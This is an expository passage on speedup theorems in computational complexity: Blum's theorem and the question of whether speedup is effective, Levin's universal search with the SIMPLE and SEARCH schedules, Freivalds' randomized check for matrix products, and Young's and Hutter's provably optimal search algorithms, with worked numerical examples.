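Blum showed in 1967 that, if r is large enough, no computable list of programs for f contains an r-speedup of every program for f. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove this for memory use by combining all the programs on the list into one.

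Suppose that some program prints the list i₁, i₂, i₃, … and that every program on the list computes f. The combined program, D, does the following on input n:

1. Mark off two tape cells.
2. Use half of the marked cells to print as much of the list as fits.
3. Use the other half to simulate each of the printed programs on input n, one after another, giving up on any that needs more space.
4. If a simulation halts, output its answer. Otherwise mark off two more cells and return to step 2.

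D computes f because every program it might take an answer from computes f. A single incorrect program on the list could make D give a wrong answer, so we can't use the list of all programs. Each simulation ends because Hartmanis and Hopcroft use machines that never run forever within a fixed stretch of tape.

Let L(n) be the number of cells that any one program on the list uses. Suppose that printing the list as far as this program takes a cells, and that simulating the program takes c cells for every cell it uses, where a and c do not depend on n. D finishes by the time half of its marked space reaches the larger of a and c · L(n). If L(n) grows without bound, D therefore uses at most 2c · L(n) cells on almost all inputs. For example, if a is 300, c is 3 and L(n) is 10,000, D needs at most 60,000 cells, six times as many as the program on the list.

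Let r(m) = m². If the program on the list were an r-speedup of D, L(n)² would be at most 2c · L(n) on almost all inputs, so L(n) would be at most 2c on those inputs, which is 6 in the example. But if every program for f has an r-speedup, memory use grows without bound, because a program with t successive speedups by squaring uses at least 2^(2ᵗ) cells on almost all inputs, assuming that every run uses at least 2 cells. So the list contains no r-speedup of D, although D is a program for f. The result holds in every other complexity measure, with a larger r to allow for the conversion between measures.

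So no program can determine, for every i, whether the construction ever cancels program i. If one could, we could use it to compute the right table for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the program that goes with each table. This list would contain an r-speedup of every program for f, which is impossible. For the same reason, no computable list can consist of all the programs for f.

### Blum's mistake and his correction

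Blum wrote in 1967 that his result about lists implied that speedup is not effective, meaning that no program can turn each program for f into a faster one. Van Emde Boas notes that this inference was a mistake, which Blum later acknowledged.

Suppose a procedure σ turned every program for f into an r-speedup. Applying σ to all the programs for f would give a list that can't exist, but we can't list those programs. We can instead start with one program p and apply σ repeatedly, which gives the computable list p, σ(p), σ(σ(p)) and so on. The program D combines the members of this list and is nearly as fast as each of them. The list contains no r-speedup of D, but σ(D) is one. We can then start a new list from σ(D), but the same thing happens again, so the argument never reaches a contradiction.

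Another argument that σ can't exist fails because it relies on a program e that doesn't compute f. This program has access to its own text, and on any input it applies σ to itself and runs the program that σ outputs. If e computed f, then σ(e) should be much faster than e. But e does little more than run σ(e), so it can't be much slower. The contradiction shows only that e doesn't compute f, which is possible because e computes whatever σ(e) computes, and σ is only guaranteed to work on programs for f.

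Blum proved that for any sufficiently large r and any function f defined on every input, no program σ can take each program for f and output an r-speedup of it. This holds even if σ is allowed to run forever or output nonsense when given a program for some other function. Blum announced the result at a conference in 1969 and published it in full in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (1971). His proof was about Turing machines, but the result carries over to other complexity measures. Claus-Peter Schnorr later gave a machine-independent proof using Raymond Smullyan's double recursion theorem, which provides a pair of programs that each have access to both programs' texts.

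The theorem requires r to be large because small speedups can be effective. For instance, packing several tape symbols into one is a mechanical procedure that works on any Turing machine.

Even when a function has a near-optimal program, there may be no general way to find it. Zeugmann (1988) considers functions that are 0 on almost all inputs and whose value at input 0 is the number of a program for the function itself. All of these functions have near-optimal programs, but no optimizer can turn every program for such a function into a near-optimal one. This is true even though we can tell whether two programs for functions in this class compute the same function by comparing their outputs on input 0.

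Zeugmann also found classes of functions for which an optimizer does exist. Some of these classes contain arbitrarily complex functions, provided that the overhead can depend on the rival program's resource use on other inputs as well as the current one.

### How long the faster program has to be

Van Emde Boas explains that, for the functions produced by the usual construction, we can put an upper limit on the length of the faster program even if we can't find it. Given program i for f, we can write down all the candidates for k = i + 1, and the length of the longest is the limit. We might then know that a much faster program exists with fewer than a million characters, without being able to identify it. Such limits also exist for the functions that Meyer and Fischer constructed.

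Blum asked whether we can always compute a limit on how long the faster program needs to be. Helm and Young (1971), in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, proved that we can't. For some functions, the increase in size needed to get a much more efficient program grows faster than any computable function.

In van Emde Boas's account, "much more efficient" means that the new program's complexity on input x + 1 is no more than the old program's on input x, for almost all x. Every program for Helm and Young's functions has an even stronger speedup. If we add up the new program's complexity on all inputs up to x + 1 and apply R to the total, the result is still no more than the old program's complexity on x.

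Robert Constable and Juris Hartmanis had tried to prove a similar result for functions with ordinary r-speedups, but van Emde Boas thought their proof was incomplete. As far as he knew in 1975, the question was still open for speedups in which the faster program's complexity function is composed with itself.

### Short programs and slow starts

A program that becomes faster only on inputs above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ has no practical value, and some people have argued from this that Blum's theorem is irrelevant to programming. Van Emde Boas answers them by comparing two ways of storing the table. If the program contains all the values of f up to v, it is efficient on practically every input, but no one can predict how long its text will be. If it contains only the count of cancelled programs, we can limit its length, but it is slow on an initial stretch of inputs whose length no one can predict.

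We can estimate where the slow stretch ends in the memory version. Suppose the last cancellation among the first k programs happens at input N. The program with the count has to replay that stage for every later input, which can take h(N − 1) cells. The replay stops mattering at roughly input N + k, when the other checks are allowed about as many cells. But N is as hard to find as v.

Schnorr proved in 1973 that no cleverer function or encoding avoids this. If R is large enough and f has R-speedups, no single program can compute from each program i for f a number b such that some R-speedup of i has a number below b and is R-faster than i on all but at most b inputs.

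The reason is that such a b would make speedup effective. Blum (1969), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, had already stated that we can find a faster program if we have a limit on the size of one that is faster on all inputs. The same idea works if we allow up to b exceptions. Take all the programs numbered below b as candidates, and build a new program that runs them alongside program i:

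- Drop any candidate that gave a wrong answer on an earlier input, or that was too slow on more than b earlier inputs. Program i provides the right answers and the costs to compare with.
- If all the remaining candidates give the same answer before program i finishes, output that answer. Otherwise wait for program i.

We never drop the R-speedup we are looking for, so any answer that all the remaining candidates agree on must be right. We eventually drop every candidate that is wrong somewhere or slow too often. On almost all inputs, the rest then agree much sooner than program i finishes. The new program must also limit the resources it uses to look back at earlier inputs, for example to no more than it uses on the current one. We have then obtained a large speedup of program i mechanically, which contradicts Blum's theorem.

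We couldn't safely drop a slow candidate without the limit on slow inputs, because the candidate might be the right program in its initial slow stretch. We also need the limit on length to keep the number of candidates finite.

*On recursive bounds for the exceptional values in speed-up* (Bridges and Calude, 1994) proves that we can use the faster program, but not the old one, to compute an input beyond which the speedup holds. This bound doesn't help us decide beforehand whether the faster program is worth looking for, because we need that program to compute it.

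For the memory function with r(t) = t², we can say more about inputs of practical size. In the variant that cancels programs together, any program i for f uses at least h(n − i) cells on every input n above i. Since h(10) is about 4 × 10⁹⁰, program i needs more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe from input i + 10 onwards. On inputs up to i, the construction sets no minimum for program i. Over a two-letter alphabet, a program of 100 characters has a number above 10³⁰, so the construction sets no minimum for it on the first 10³⁰ inputs.

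A faster program for this function therefore helps in practice only if it postpones the point at which the computation becomes impossible. Beyond that point, neither the faster program nor the slower one can be run to completion. Hartmanis and Hopcroft acknowledge that programmers usually want to compute f on one input or a finite range of inputs, and that a speedup on almost all inputs isn't quite what they are looking for.

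### Faster programs with finitely many errors

We can find faster programs mechanically if we settle for pseudo-speedups, which may give wrong answers on finitely many inputs.

For Blum's f, it is easy to write a program that saves memory but gives finitely many wrong answers. Given program 40 for f, we can write a new program that follows the construction but never checks programs 1 to 41. In the variant of the construction that cancels programs together, the new program is wrong only where the construction cancels one of those 41 programs, so it makes at most 41 errors. On almost all inputs, it saves as much memory as a program with the correct table for those 41.

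If we could always find the errors, we could correct them with a short table and have a true speedup. Blum's 1971 theorem rules out any general method for doing this.

Blum also proved, more generally, that if R is increasing and large enough, a single procedure produces an R-pseudo-speedup of any program for any function whose programs all have R-pseudo-speedups. As van Emde Boas describes the idea, the new program searches for a more efficient program while it answers inputs, and gives only finitely many wrong answers before it finds one. For a general function, there may be no useful limit on the number of errors, and they could occur on every input that anyone cares about.

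### Faster programs on infinitely many inputs

Another way to weaken the requirement is to keep every answer correct but ask for a speedup on infinitely many inputs instead of almost all. The new program can then be much slower than the old one on other inputs. Running the two in parallel gives a program that is still much faster on infinitely many inputs and never much slower than the old one.

Hartmanis gave van Emde Boas an example in which this kind of speedup is easy to find. Let A be a set of strings x#w, where x is the text of a program and |x| is its length. A string of length n belongs to A if program x, run on the whole string, either rejects it or uses more than 2ⁿ/|x| cells. We can decide membership by simulating x within this limit, which takes about 2ⁿ cells.

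Let y be any program that decides A, and suppose it is given a string y#w. If the string were not in A, then by the definition of A, program y would accept it, which would be the wrong answer. So the string is in A, and program y accepts it. By the definition of A, it must use more than 2ⁿ/|y| cells to do so.

This holds for every w, so a better program can immediately accept any string that begins with y# and run program y on all other strings. If y has 20 characters, the new program saves more than 6 × 10²⁸ cells on a string of length 100 that begins with y#. But the new program has its own text, y′, and is slow on strings that begin with y′#. We can repeat the fix as many times as we like, but each fix only helps with strings that have one particular beginning.

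Van Emde Boas shows that the same thing happens with a more natural problem. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and the problem is to decide whether a given expression leaves out any string. If expressions can use squaring, which stands for two copies of part of the pattern in a row, the problem requires exponential memory. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed how to translate other problems that need this much memory into questions about such expressions. So for every program that solves the problem, there is another that uses only logarithmic memory on infinitely many expressions for which the first uses exponential memory.

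*On complexity properties of recursively enumerable sets* (Blum and Marques, 1973) uses "speedable" in a different sense, for functions whose programs have speedups on infinitely many inputs for every computable r. No function defined on every input has such speedups for every r, just as none has speedups on almost all inputs for every r. Blum's f is defined on every input, so it is not speedable in this sense. One function that is speedable outputs 1 on every theorem of arithmetic and is undefined on other sentences.

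They proved that such speedups are effective exactly when the function's graph, the set of its input–output pairs, is subcreative. Subcreativity is a weaker form of creativity. A set is creative if some program lists its members and some procedure, given any program that supposedly halts on exactly the non-members, names an input on which that program is wrong. For a subcreative set, the procedure doesn't have to name the input. It only has to produce a program that halts on that input and on every input where the original program halts.

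According to van Emde Boas, the theorems of most natural undecidable theories form creative sets, so we can effectively make any program that recognizes them faster on infinitely many theorems. He thought it highly unlikely that a function like Blum's, which has speedups on almost all inputs, could represent an interesting theory.

Functions with speedups are nevertheless not rare in a topological sense. In *Recursive Baire Classification and Speedable Functions*, Calude, Istrate and Zimand (1992) call a set of functions small if a computable sequence of very sparse sets covers it. A set is very sparse if we can extend any finite list of values to a list that no function in the set begins with. They proved that the set of functions with speedups on almost all inputs is not small, and that the set of functions with speedups on infinitely many inputs is large.

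## When answers can be checked: Levin's universal search

The program D, which ran a list of programs side by side, worked only because every program on the list computed f. For many problems, however, we can test an answer much faster than we know how to find one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that they are 83 and 97 by multiplying the two numbers and checking that both are prime. Levin's universal search runs every possible program, including the wrong ones, and ignores any output that fails such a test. If we count the time for checking, no program can beat it by more than a constant factor.

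### Levin's theorem of 1973

In the simplest kind of search problem, we are given x and must find a y with g(y) = x, where g is a function we can compute quickly. For factoring, g multiplies a list of primes. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin allows any relation between x and y that a program can test in time polynomial in the length of x. One of his examples is to fill a grid with whole numbers from 1 to 100, given the numbers on the border and a rule about which numbers may be neighbours.

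Levin proved that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of x. In a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he recalled that his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract. Kolmogorov cared more about the paper's other result, now known as NP-completeness, but agreed to let Levin include both.

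The optimality theorem attracted little notice. According to Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, this was because the other result in Levin's 1973 paper overshadowed it and the paper didn't describe the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot's colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned what Levin's algorithm was, and one of them, Sazonov, published his own in 1980.

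### Running every program at once

The description in Hutter (2002), *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, is short. Write programs in binary, and let l(p) be the length of program p in bits. Given x:

1. Run all programs on x in parallel, giving program p a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the total time.
2. Whenever a program outputs some y, use that program's share of the time to compute g(y).
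3. If g(y) = x, output y and stop. Otherwise discard y and carry on with the other programs.

The fractions must not add up to more than 1. If every binary text were a program, the texts 0 and 1 would get half the time each and leave none for longer programs. The usual solution is to use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, their fractions would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

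Now suppose that program p outputs a right answer for x after time_p(x) steps, and that checking this answer takes check(x) steps. Since p gets one step in every 2^l(p), it has had enough time for both once the whole search has taken

2^l(p) × (time_p(x) + check(x)) steps.

By then the search has stopped, either with p's answer or with a correct one from another program. If p is 10 bits long and runs for 5,000 steps, and its answer takes 1,000 steps to check, the search takes at most 1,024 × 6,000 = 6,144,000 steps.

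The bound holds without exception for every x on which p gives a right answer, even if p is wrong or runs forever on other inputs. Nobody has to know p or prove that it works.

The derivation assumes that we can simulate many programs and switch between them without losing time. Levin stated his theorem for Kolmogorov–Uspensky algorithms, a model of computation based on graphs, because theorists considered Turing machines too restricted for meaningful lower bounds on speed. Hutter measures all programs, including the search, on one universal machine. This rules out speedups that come from packing several tape symbols into one, because such speedups need a different machine.

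### SIMPLE and SEARCH

An actual program can't start infinitely many others at once, so it needs a schedule. Hutter describes two from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi.

SIMPLE numbers the programs and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and program k gets one step in every 2ᵏ. If program k needs T steps, including the check, SIMPLE takes at most 2ᵏ · T + 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. For example, program 3 runs at steps 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36. If it needs five steps, it finishes at step 36, within the bound of 44.

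SEARCH works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, starting each from the beginning. Because the shares add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps. A 3-bit program that needs 100 steps gets 64 in phase 9 and 128 in phase 10, so it finishes in phase 10. The ten phases take at most 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 steps in total. In general, the restarts and the unsuccessful phases raise the bound from 2^l(p) · T to less than four times that.

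The schedules differ in the constant. If we number programs by length, a 20-bit program can have a number as high as about a million. SIMPLE then gives it one step in every 2^1,000,000, while SEARCH gives it about one in a million. SEARCH also benefits when a long program has a short description. If a program's text contains a million zeros in a row, a much shorter program can write out that text and run it, and the exponent then depends on the shorter program's length.

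Hutter shows that SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a fixed factor. SEARCH is itself a program with some number s, and SIMPLE runs it at every 2ˢ-th step, so the factor is 2ˢ. This contradicts Li and Vitányi, who suggested that SIMPLE also behaves worse than SEARCH as k grows. Hutter still recommends SEARCH in practice because 2ˢ is rather large.

Levin himself describes the algorithm as an ordering of the possible answers. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, published in 1984, he tries candidates y in increasing order of a quantity called Kt. With logarithms to base 2, Kt is the smallest value of

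l(p) + log₂ T

over all programs p that produce y from x, where T is the time that p takes, including the check. An answer that a 10-bit program produces in 2²⁰ steps has the same value, 30, as one that a 20-bit program produces in 2¹⁰ steps. Since 2^(l(p) + log₂ T) = 2^l(p) · T, this ordering leads to the same bound as before.

The algorithm is therefore still an exhaustive search, but it doesn't try the shortest answers first. Trakhtenbrot had spent years studying whether some problems make exhaustive search unavoidable, and he thought this result showed that, in a sense, they do. Levin points out that Kt also has the advantage of applying to a single input. We can ask how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's theorem in particular, whereas ordinary complexity theory only describes how the difficulty grows over an infinite family of theorems.

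### Two programs whose bounds cross

Suppose two programs solve the same search problem. One is 20 bits long and takes n² steps on inputs of length n, and the other is 40 bits long and takes n steps. Both step counts include checking the answer. Universal search meets both bounds below.

| Input length n | Bound from the 20-bit program, 2²⁰ · n² | Bound from the 40-bit program, 2⁴⁰ · n |
|---|---|---|
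| 1,000 | 1.05 × 10¹² | 1.10 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.05 × 10²⁴ | 1.10 × 10²¹ |

The 40-bit program is faster for every n above 1 when run on its own. But universal search gives it so little time that it improves the search's guarantee only when n is above 2²⁰, or about a million. At n = 1,000, the slower program gives the better bound, which is still about a billion times the 1,000 steps that the faster program needs on its own.

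These are upper limits. The search may finish much sooner on a particular input, for example if a very short program happens to print the right answer.

### What "optimal up to a constant factor" means

The claim for universal search, S, is that for every program p there is a constant c such that

time_S(x) ≤ c · (time_p(x) + check(x))

for every x on which p gives a right answer. We can take c to be 2^l(p), or a small multiple of it for a schedule such as SEARCH. It stays the same however long x becomes, but it depends on p, and no single c works for all programs.

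Suppose, for example, that some problem had, for every k, a program of 10k bits that solved it in n²/2ᵏ steps on long inputs. The program for k = 1 would give universal search a bound of 2¹⁰ · n²/2 = 512n² steps. The program for k = 2 would give 262,144n², and later programs would give still weaker bounds. So the search might always take 512n² steps and still be optimal up to a constant factor, even though longer and longer programs would beat it by factors of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on without limit.

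Nobody knows whether natural search problems behave like this. Levin asks about colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that connected points always differ. Universal search gives an algorithm for this that no other can beat by more than a constant factor, even on a selected set of graphs. But for every algorithm for the problem, there may be another that is ten times as fast on infinitely many graphs, or there may be a "perfect" algorithm for which no such faster one exists.

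The constants are enormous for programs of any realistic size. If a 40-bit program solves a problem in one second, universal search is guaranteed to solve it only within about 35,000 years. Sheffield (2023), in *the best algorithm ever*, uses a version that, like SIMPLE, lists programs alphabetically and gives each one half the share of the one before. He estimates that a couple of lines of Python come after something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ other texts, which makes the constant about 2^(2¹⁰⁰⁰). In SEARCH the constant would be nearer to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

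Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Since every unnecessary bit in a program doubles the search time, such a method would need a language that wastes very few bits. He admits that this is only a feeling. Hutter mentions that researchers have successfully applied Levin search when they used it with care.

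The theorem applies to factoring because a program can check a list of prime factors in polynomial time, as Fortnow notes in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*. If any program factors numbers in polynomial time, universal search does too, though with an impractical constant. We can write down this algorithm today, but we don't know whether it runs in polynomial time.

### Why Blum's theorem still holds

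Blum's theorem concerns functions, which have exactly one right answer for each input. Universal search can compute a function f if we have a checker, a program that tests whether a proposed value of f(x) is right. Suppose first that checking a value never takes longer than computing f(x), whichever program computes it. Then the bound for S is at most 2c · time_p(x) for every program p that computes f.

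This makes S a near-optimal program with, for example, the overhead function h(m) = m². Another program p would beat S by more than this overhead only if time_p(x)² < time_S(x) on almost all inputs. That would require time_p(x) < 2c on almost all inputs, which is impossible if the running time of every program for f grows without bound. The argument holds for any constant c, because m² eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of m.

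So a function with a cheap checker is not speedable by squaring. We can also turn the argument around to find out how expensive a checker for a speedable function has to be. Let f be a function for which every program has an r-speedup with r(m) = m², and take any checker for f. Universal search with this checker computes f, so it has an r-speedup j. For almost all x,

time_j(x)² ≤ time_S(x) ≤ 2^l(j) · (time_j(x) + check(x)).

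Rearranging gives

check(x) ≥ time_j(x)² / 2^l(j) − time_j(x).

If j has 40 bits, then on almost all inputs where j takes 10¹⁵ steps, checking the answer takes at least 9 × 10¹⁷ steps. Since f is speedable, j's running time grows without bound, so checking eventually takes longer than running j by any factor we choose.

Every checker for f is therefore much slower than some program that computes f. A checker that runs j and compares the result with the proposed value would be faster, but by the same argument, some program for f is much faster than that checker too. Universal search is not near-optimal for such a function with any checker, because checking eventually accounts for nearly all the time in the bound.

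Checking doesn't help when a function f has only the values yes and no, because a checker for f is already a program for f. Given x and the proposed answer "yes", the checker accepts if f(x) is yes and rejects if f(x) is no. Since Blum's theorem holds even for functions with two values, there are speedable functions for which universal search gives no advantage.

Levin warns that we can create false speedups by leaving the final check out of the running time. Some relations between x and y are speedable, meaning that for every program that tests them, there is a much faster one. If the running time excludes this test, a search problem based on such a relation can appear to have no optimal algorithm.

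### Multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication has one right answer for each input and no obvious fast way to check it. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found an identity that reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 when we apply it repeatedly to blocks of the matrices. Others then found identities that reduce the exponent further.

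Monroe (2009), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, notes that there is no best identity of this kind. We might therefore suspect that matrix multiplication resembles Blum's function, with an endless sequence of faster programs and no optimal one. Hutter gave matrix multiplication as an example of a problem unsuited to Levin search, because the fastest way he considered to check a product was to compute it again.

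A randomized check by Rūsiņš Freivalds removes this obstacle. It tests whether AB = C by choosing a random vector v of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² multiplications of numbers, because it avoids computing AB. If C is right, the two results always agree.

If C is wrong, they disagree for at least half of all vectors v. Some entry of C, in row a and column b, must be wrong. Changing the b-th entry of v changes the difference between the two results in row a, so if two vectors differ only in their b-th entry, at least one of them reveals the error.

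For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The product AB has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). Suppose a program outputs the rows (2, 1) and (4, 5) instead.

| v | A(Bv) | Cv | Does v reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | no |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 5) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 9) | yes |

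Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the repetitions take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the standard method.

Sheffield combines this check with universal search. The search may test many wrong products, so a fixed error rate for each test isn't good enough. He therefore doubles the number of repetitions from each program to the next. If each program's output is tested once, with 10 repetitions for the first program, 20 for the second, 40 for the third and so on, the chance of ever accepting a wrong product is below 1 in 1,000. Adding one repetition each time instead of doubling would keep the chance below 1 in 500 with far fewer repetitions. Either way, the number of repetitions depends on the program and not on n, so it only increases that program's constant.

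Any program that multiplies matrices needs at least n² steps to write down the n² entries of the result, so the check adds at most a constant factor. This gives us a randomized algorithm that no matrix multiplication program can beat by more than a constant factor. If we accept a small chance of error, then, matrix multiplication can't behave like Blum's function.

Until recently nobody knew the exponent of this algorithm's running time. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that, for every ε > 0, we can multiply n × n matrices with O(n^(9/4 + ε)) arithmetic operations. The proof didn't construct the algorithms explicitly, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later did. Universal search doesn't need the construction, because knowing that a program with a given exponent exists is enough to know that the search achieves that exponent too.

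In November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also a lower bound. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the computer-checked version of the theorem applies to programs that carry out a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Universal search also runs programs that work on the individual bits of the entries, so the lower bound doesn't automatically apply to it. An exponent also doesn't determine the running time up to a constant factor, because it ignores factors such as log n. The exact running time of universal search is therefore still unknown, even though the algorithm is optimal.

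### Inputs without an answer and slow checks

Plain universal search never stops if x has no answer, because no output ever passes the check. This doesn't matter for factoring or matrix multiplication, where an answer always exists. But many search problems have inputs with no answer, such as a logical formula that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. Trakhtenbrot points out that Levin's theorem does not bound the running time on those inputs.

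If the length of y is limited, we can make the search stop by testing every possible answer in parallel with it. A limit of 50 bits allows about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ candidates, and if all of them fail, there is no answer. If we divide the time equally between the two, this at most doubles the time on inputs that have an answer. On inputs without one, it takes as long as trying every candidate, and a cleverer program might recognize much sooner that none will work. Trakhtenbrot mentions an open question that Juris Hartmanis promoted, whether some algorithm is optimal in both cases.

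Universal search also takes at least as long as checking a right answer, because it must do so before it can stop. If a program finds the answer in n steps but checking it takes n³, universal search takes at least n³ steps. It is then slower than the program by a factor of at least n², which is not a constant. Hutter's algorithm avoids this minimum by running only programs that have been proved correct, so it doesn't have to check their answers.

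## When rivals must be proved correct: Young's and Hutter's algorithms

An algorithm that runs only programs proved correct works even for functions whose values we have no quick way to check, and the time needed to find a proof doesn't grow with the input. But we can claim that the algorithm is fastest only among programs that have such a proof.

### Young's optimizer

In *Optimization Among Provably Equivalent Programs* (1975), a technical report that Young published in the *Journal of the ACM* two years later, Paul Young fixed a formal system and called two programs provably equivalent if the system proves that they compute the same function. He showed that from any program p we can effectively build a program q for the same function that is almost as fast as every program provably equivalent to p. On input x, q does the following:

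1. List theorems of the formal system for about log₂ x steps, and note every program that one of them states to be equivalent to p.
2. Run p and the noted programs in parallel, and output the first answer.

Since log₂ x is about the length of x in binary, the first step takes about as long as reading the input. For x = 10³⁰ it takes about 100 steps.

Suppose the listing takes s steps to reach the theorem that program j is equivalent to p. Then q runs j on every input above 2ˢ. The listing can produce at most log₂ x programs in log₂ x steps, so if they all get equal shares of the time, q takes roughly log₂ x times as long as j. If j reads its whole input, it needs at least log₂ x steps, so q's running time is little more than the square of j's. Unequal shares, like those in universal search, would replace the factor log₂ x with a constant that depends on j.

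The number of exceptions is finite but can be very large. If the theorem about j appears after a million steps, q doesn't run j on any input below 2^1,000,000, a number with 301,030 digits. On those inputs q still gives correct answers, but it can't use j to compute them faster.

Young's procedure doesn't contradict Blum's theorem that no procedure can turn every program for a speedable function into a much faster one, because q is no improvement on p when p is already about as fast as any program provably equivalent to it.

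Young also showed that near-optimality itself may be unprovable. To see how this can happen, let b be a near-optimal program with overhead h, and suppose its running time grows without bound. Let b′ be a program that does the following on input x:

1. Run b and count its steps. Call the number m.
2. Spend m more steps going through the proofs of the formal system in search of a contradiction.
3. If the search found one, wait for another 2h(m) steps.
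4. Output b's answer.

The system can prove that b′ is correct, because b′ always outputs b's answer. If the system is consistent, b′ takes about twice as long as b, so it is near-optimal with overhead 2h. If the system is inconsistent, the search succeeds on almost all inputs, and b′ is slower than b by more than this overhead. A proof that b′ is near-optimal would therefore prove the system consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

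### Hutter's three processes

Hutter's 2002 paper, which doesn't cite Young's, adds time bounds to the search. Its algorithm, M, starts from p\*, which is either a program or a formal specification of a function. Each competitor is a program p paired with a program t that computes a time bound for p. A pair qualifies if there is a proof in the formal system that, for every input y, p gives the same output as p\* and takes at most t(y) steps.

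Hutter runs three processes at once on input x.

| Process | Share of the time | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Goes through all proofs and puts every pair that qualifies on a list |
| B | 10% | Computes t(x) for the pairs on the list, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far |
| C | 80% | Runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it halts |

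B divides its time as universal search does, giving each pair (p, t) a fraction 2^(−l(p) − l(t)), where l(p) and l(t) are the lengths of p and t in bits. In each round, C runs the program with the lowest bound so far, starting it from the beginning. Until B has computed a bound, C runs p\*.

For example, suppose B computes its first bound, 3,000 steps for a program p, when M has been running for 1,000 steps. C has taken 800 of those steps and is in its 512-step round. It finishes that round with p\*, then runs p in rounds of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 steps until p halts. If p needs all 3,000 steps, it halts in the 4,096-step round, when M has been running for about 8,900 steps. If p needs only 900 steps, it halts in the 1,024-step round, after about 2,400 steps of M.

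### Where the 5 comes from

Hutter proves that for every pair that qualifies, and for every x,

time_M(x) ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · time_t(x) + c,

where time_t(x) is the time needed to compute t(x). The numbers d and c depend on the pair and its proof but not on x. We don't need to know p, t or the proof to run M.

The derivation follows the three processes. Let L be the length in bits of the proof for the pair.

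- There are fewer than 2^(L + 1) proofs of at most L bits, and checking one takes O(L²) steps. Process A gets a tenth of the time, so the pair is on the list by time T_A, which is at most 10 · 2^(L + 1) · O(L²).
- Process B then needs time_t(x) steps for this pair. It has computed t(x) by time T_B, which is at most T_A + 10 · 2^(l(p) + l(t)) · time_t(x).
- At time T_B, process C is in some round of k steps. The earlier rounds took k − 1 steps in total, so k is at most 0.8 · T_B. If t(x) is less than 2k, the next round is long enough. C completes it within 4k of its own steps, so M stops by time 4k/0.8, which is at most 4 · T_B.
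- If t(x) is 2k or more, C has to reach a round longer than t(x). The first such round has at most 2t(x) steps, and together with all the earlier rounds it takes fewer than 4t(x). M therefore stops by time 4t(x)/0.8 = 5t(x).

In either case M stops by time 4 · T_B + 5t(x), which gives

d = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t)) and c = 40 · 2^(L + 1) · O(L²).

The constant 5 is the product of 2, 2 and 5/4. The last round can be twice as long as necessary, the earlier rounds double the total, and C runs for only four fifths of the time. The worst case occurs when the bound is a power of 2. If t(x) = 4,096, a round of 4,096 steps is just too short, because Hutter requires the program to halt in fewer steps than the round allows. The rounds up to and including the one of 8,192 steps take 16,383 steps in total, or 20,479 steps of M's time, which is just under 5 · 4,096 = 20,480.

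Giving C a larger share reduces the factor to 4 + ε for any ε > 0, but makes the constants larger. Hutter couldn't reduce the factor further in 2002, but *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* cites a personal communication from him from the same year for the claim that it can be made smaller than 1 + ε.

Dropping the rounds is one way to bring the factor close to 1. Since B has computed the bound as a number, C can run the best program without interruption and track the maximum number of steps it has left. C switches only if another program's bound is below this count. Once B has computed t(x), the count is at most t(x), and every step of C reduces it by 1. C gets 80% of the time, so M stops by time T_B + t(x)/0.8, a factor of 1.25. If C gets 99%, the factor is about 1.01, but A and B get only 0.5% each instead of 10%, so they take twenty times as long.

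Like the bound for universal search, all of this assumes that simulating and switching take no time. On a machine that does one thing at a time, Hutter suggests running everything for a limited time and then starting again with twice the limit. He estimates that this makes A and B at most four times slower and doesn't affect C.

### How large the constants are

For a 100-bit program and a 100-bit time bound, d is 40 · 2²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁶¹. If the proof has 1,000 bits, c is about 10³⁰⁹ before multiplying by the constant hidden in O(L²). The table shows how quickly both grow.

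| Bits in p | Bits in t | Bits in the proof | d | c, without the hidden factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 4 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 6 × 10⁶¹ | 9 × 10³⁰⁸ |
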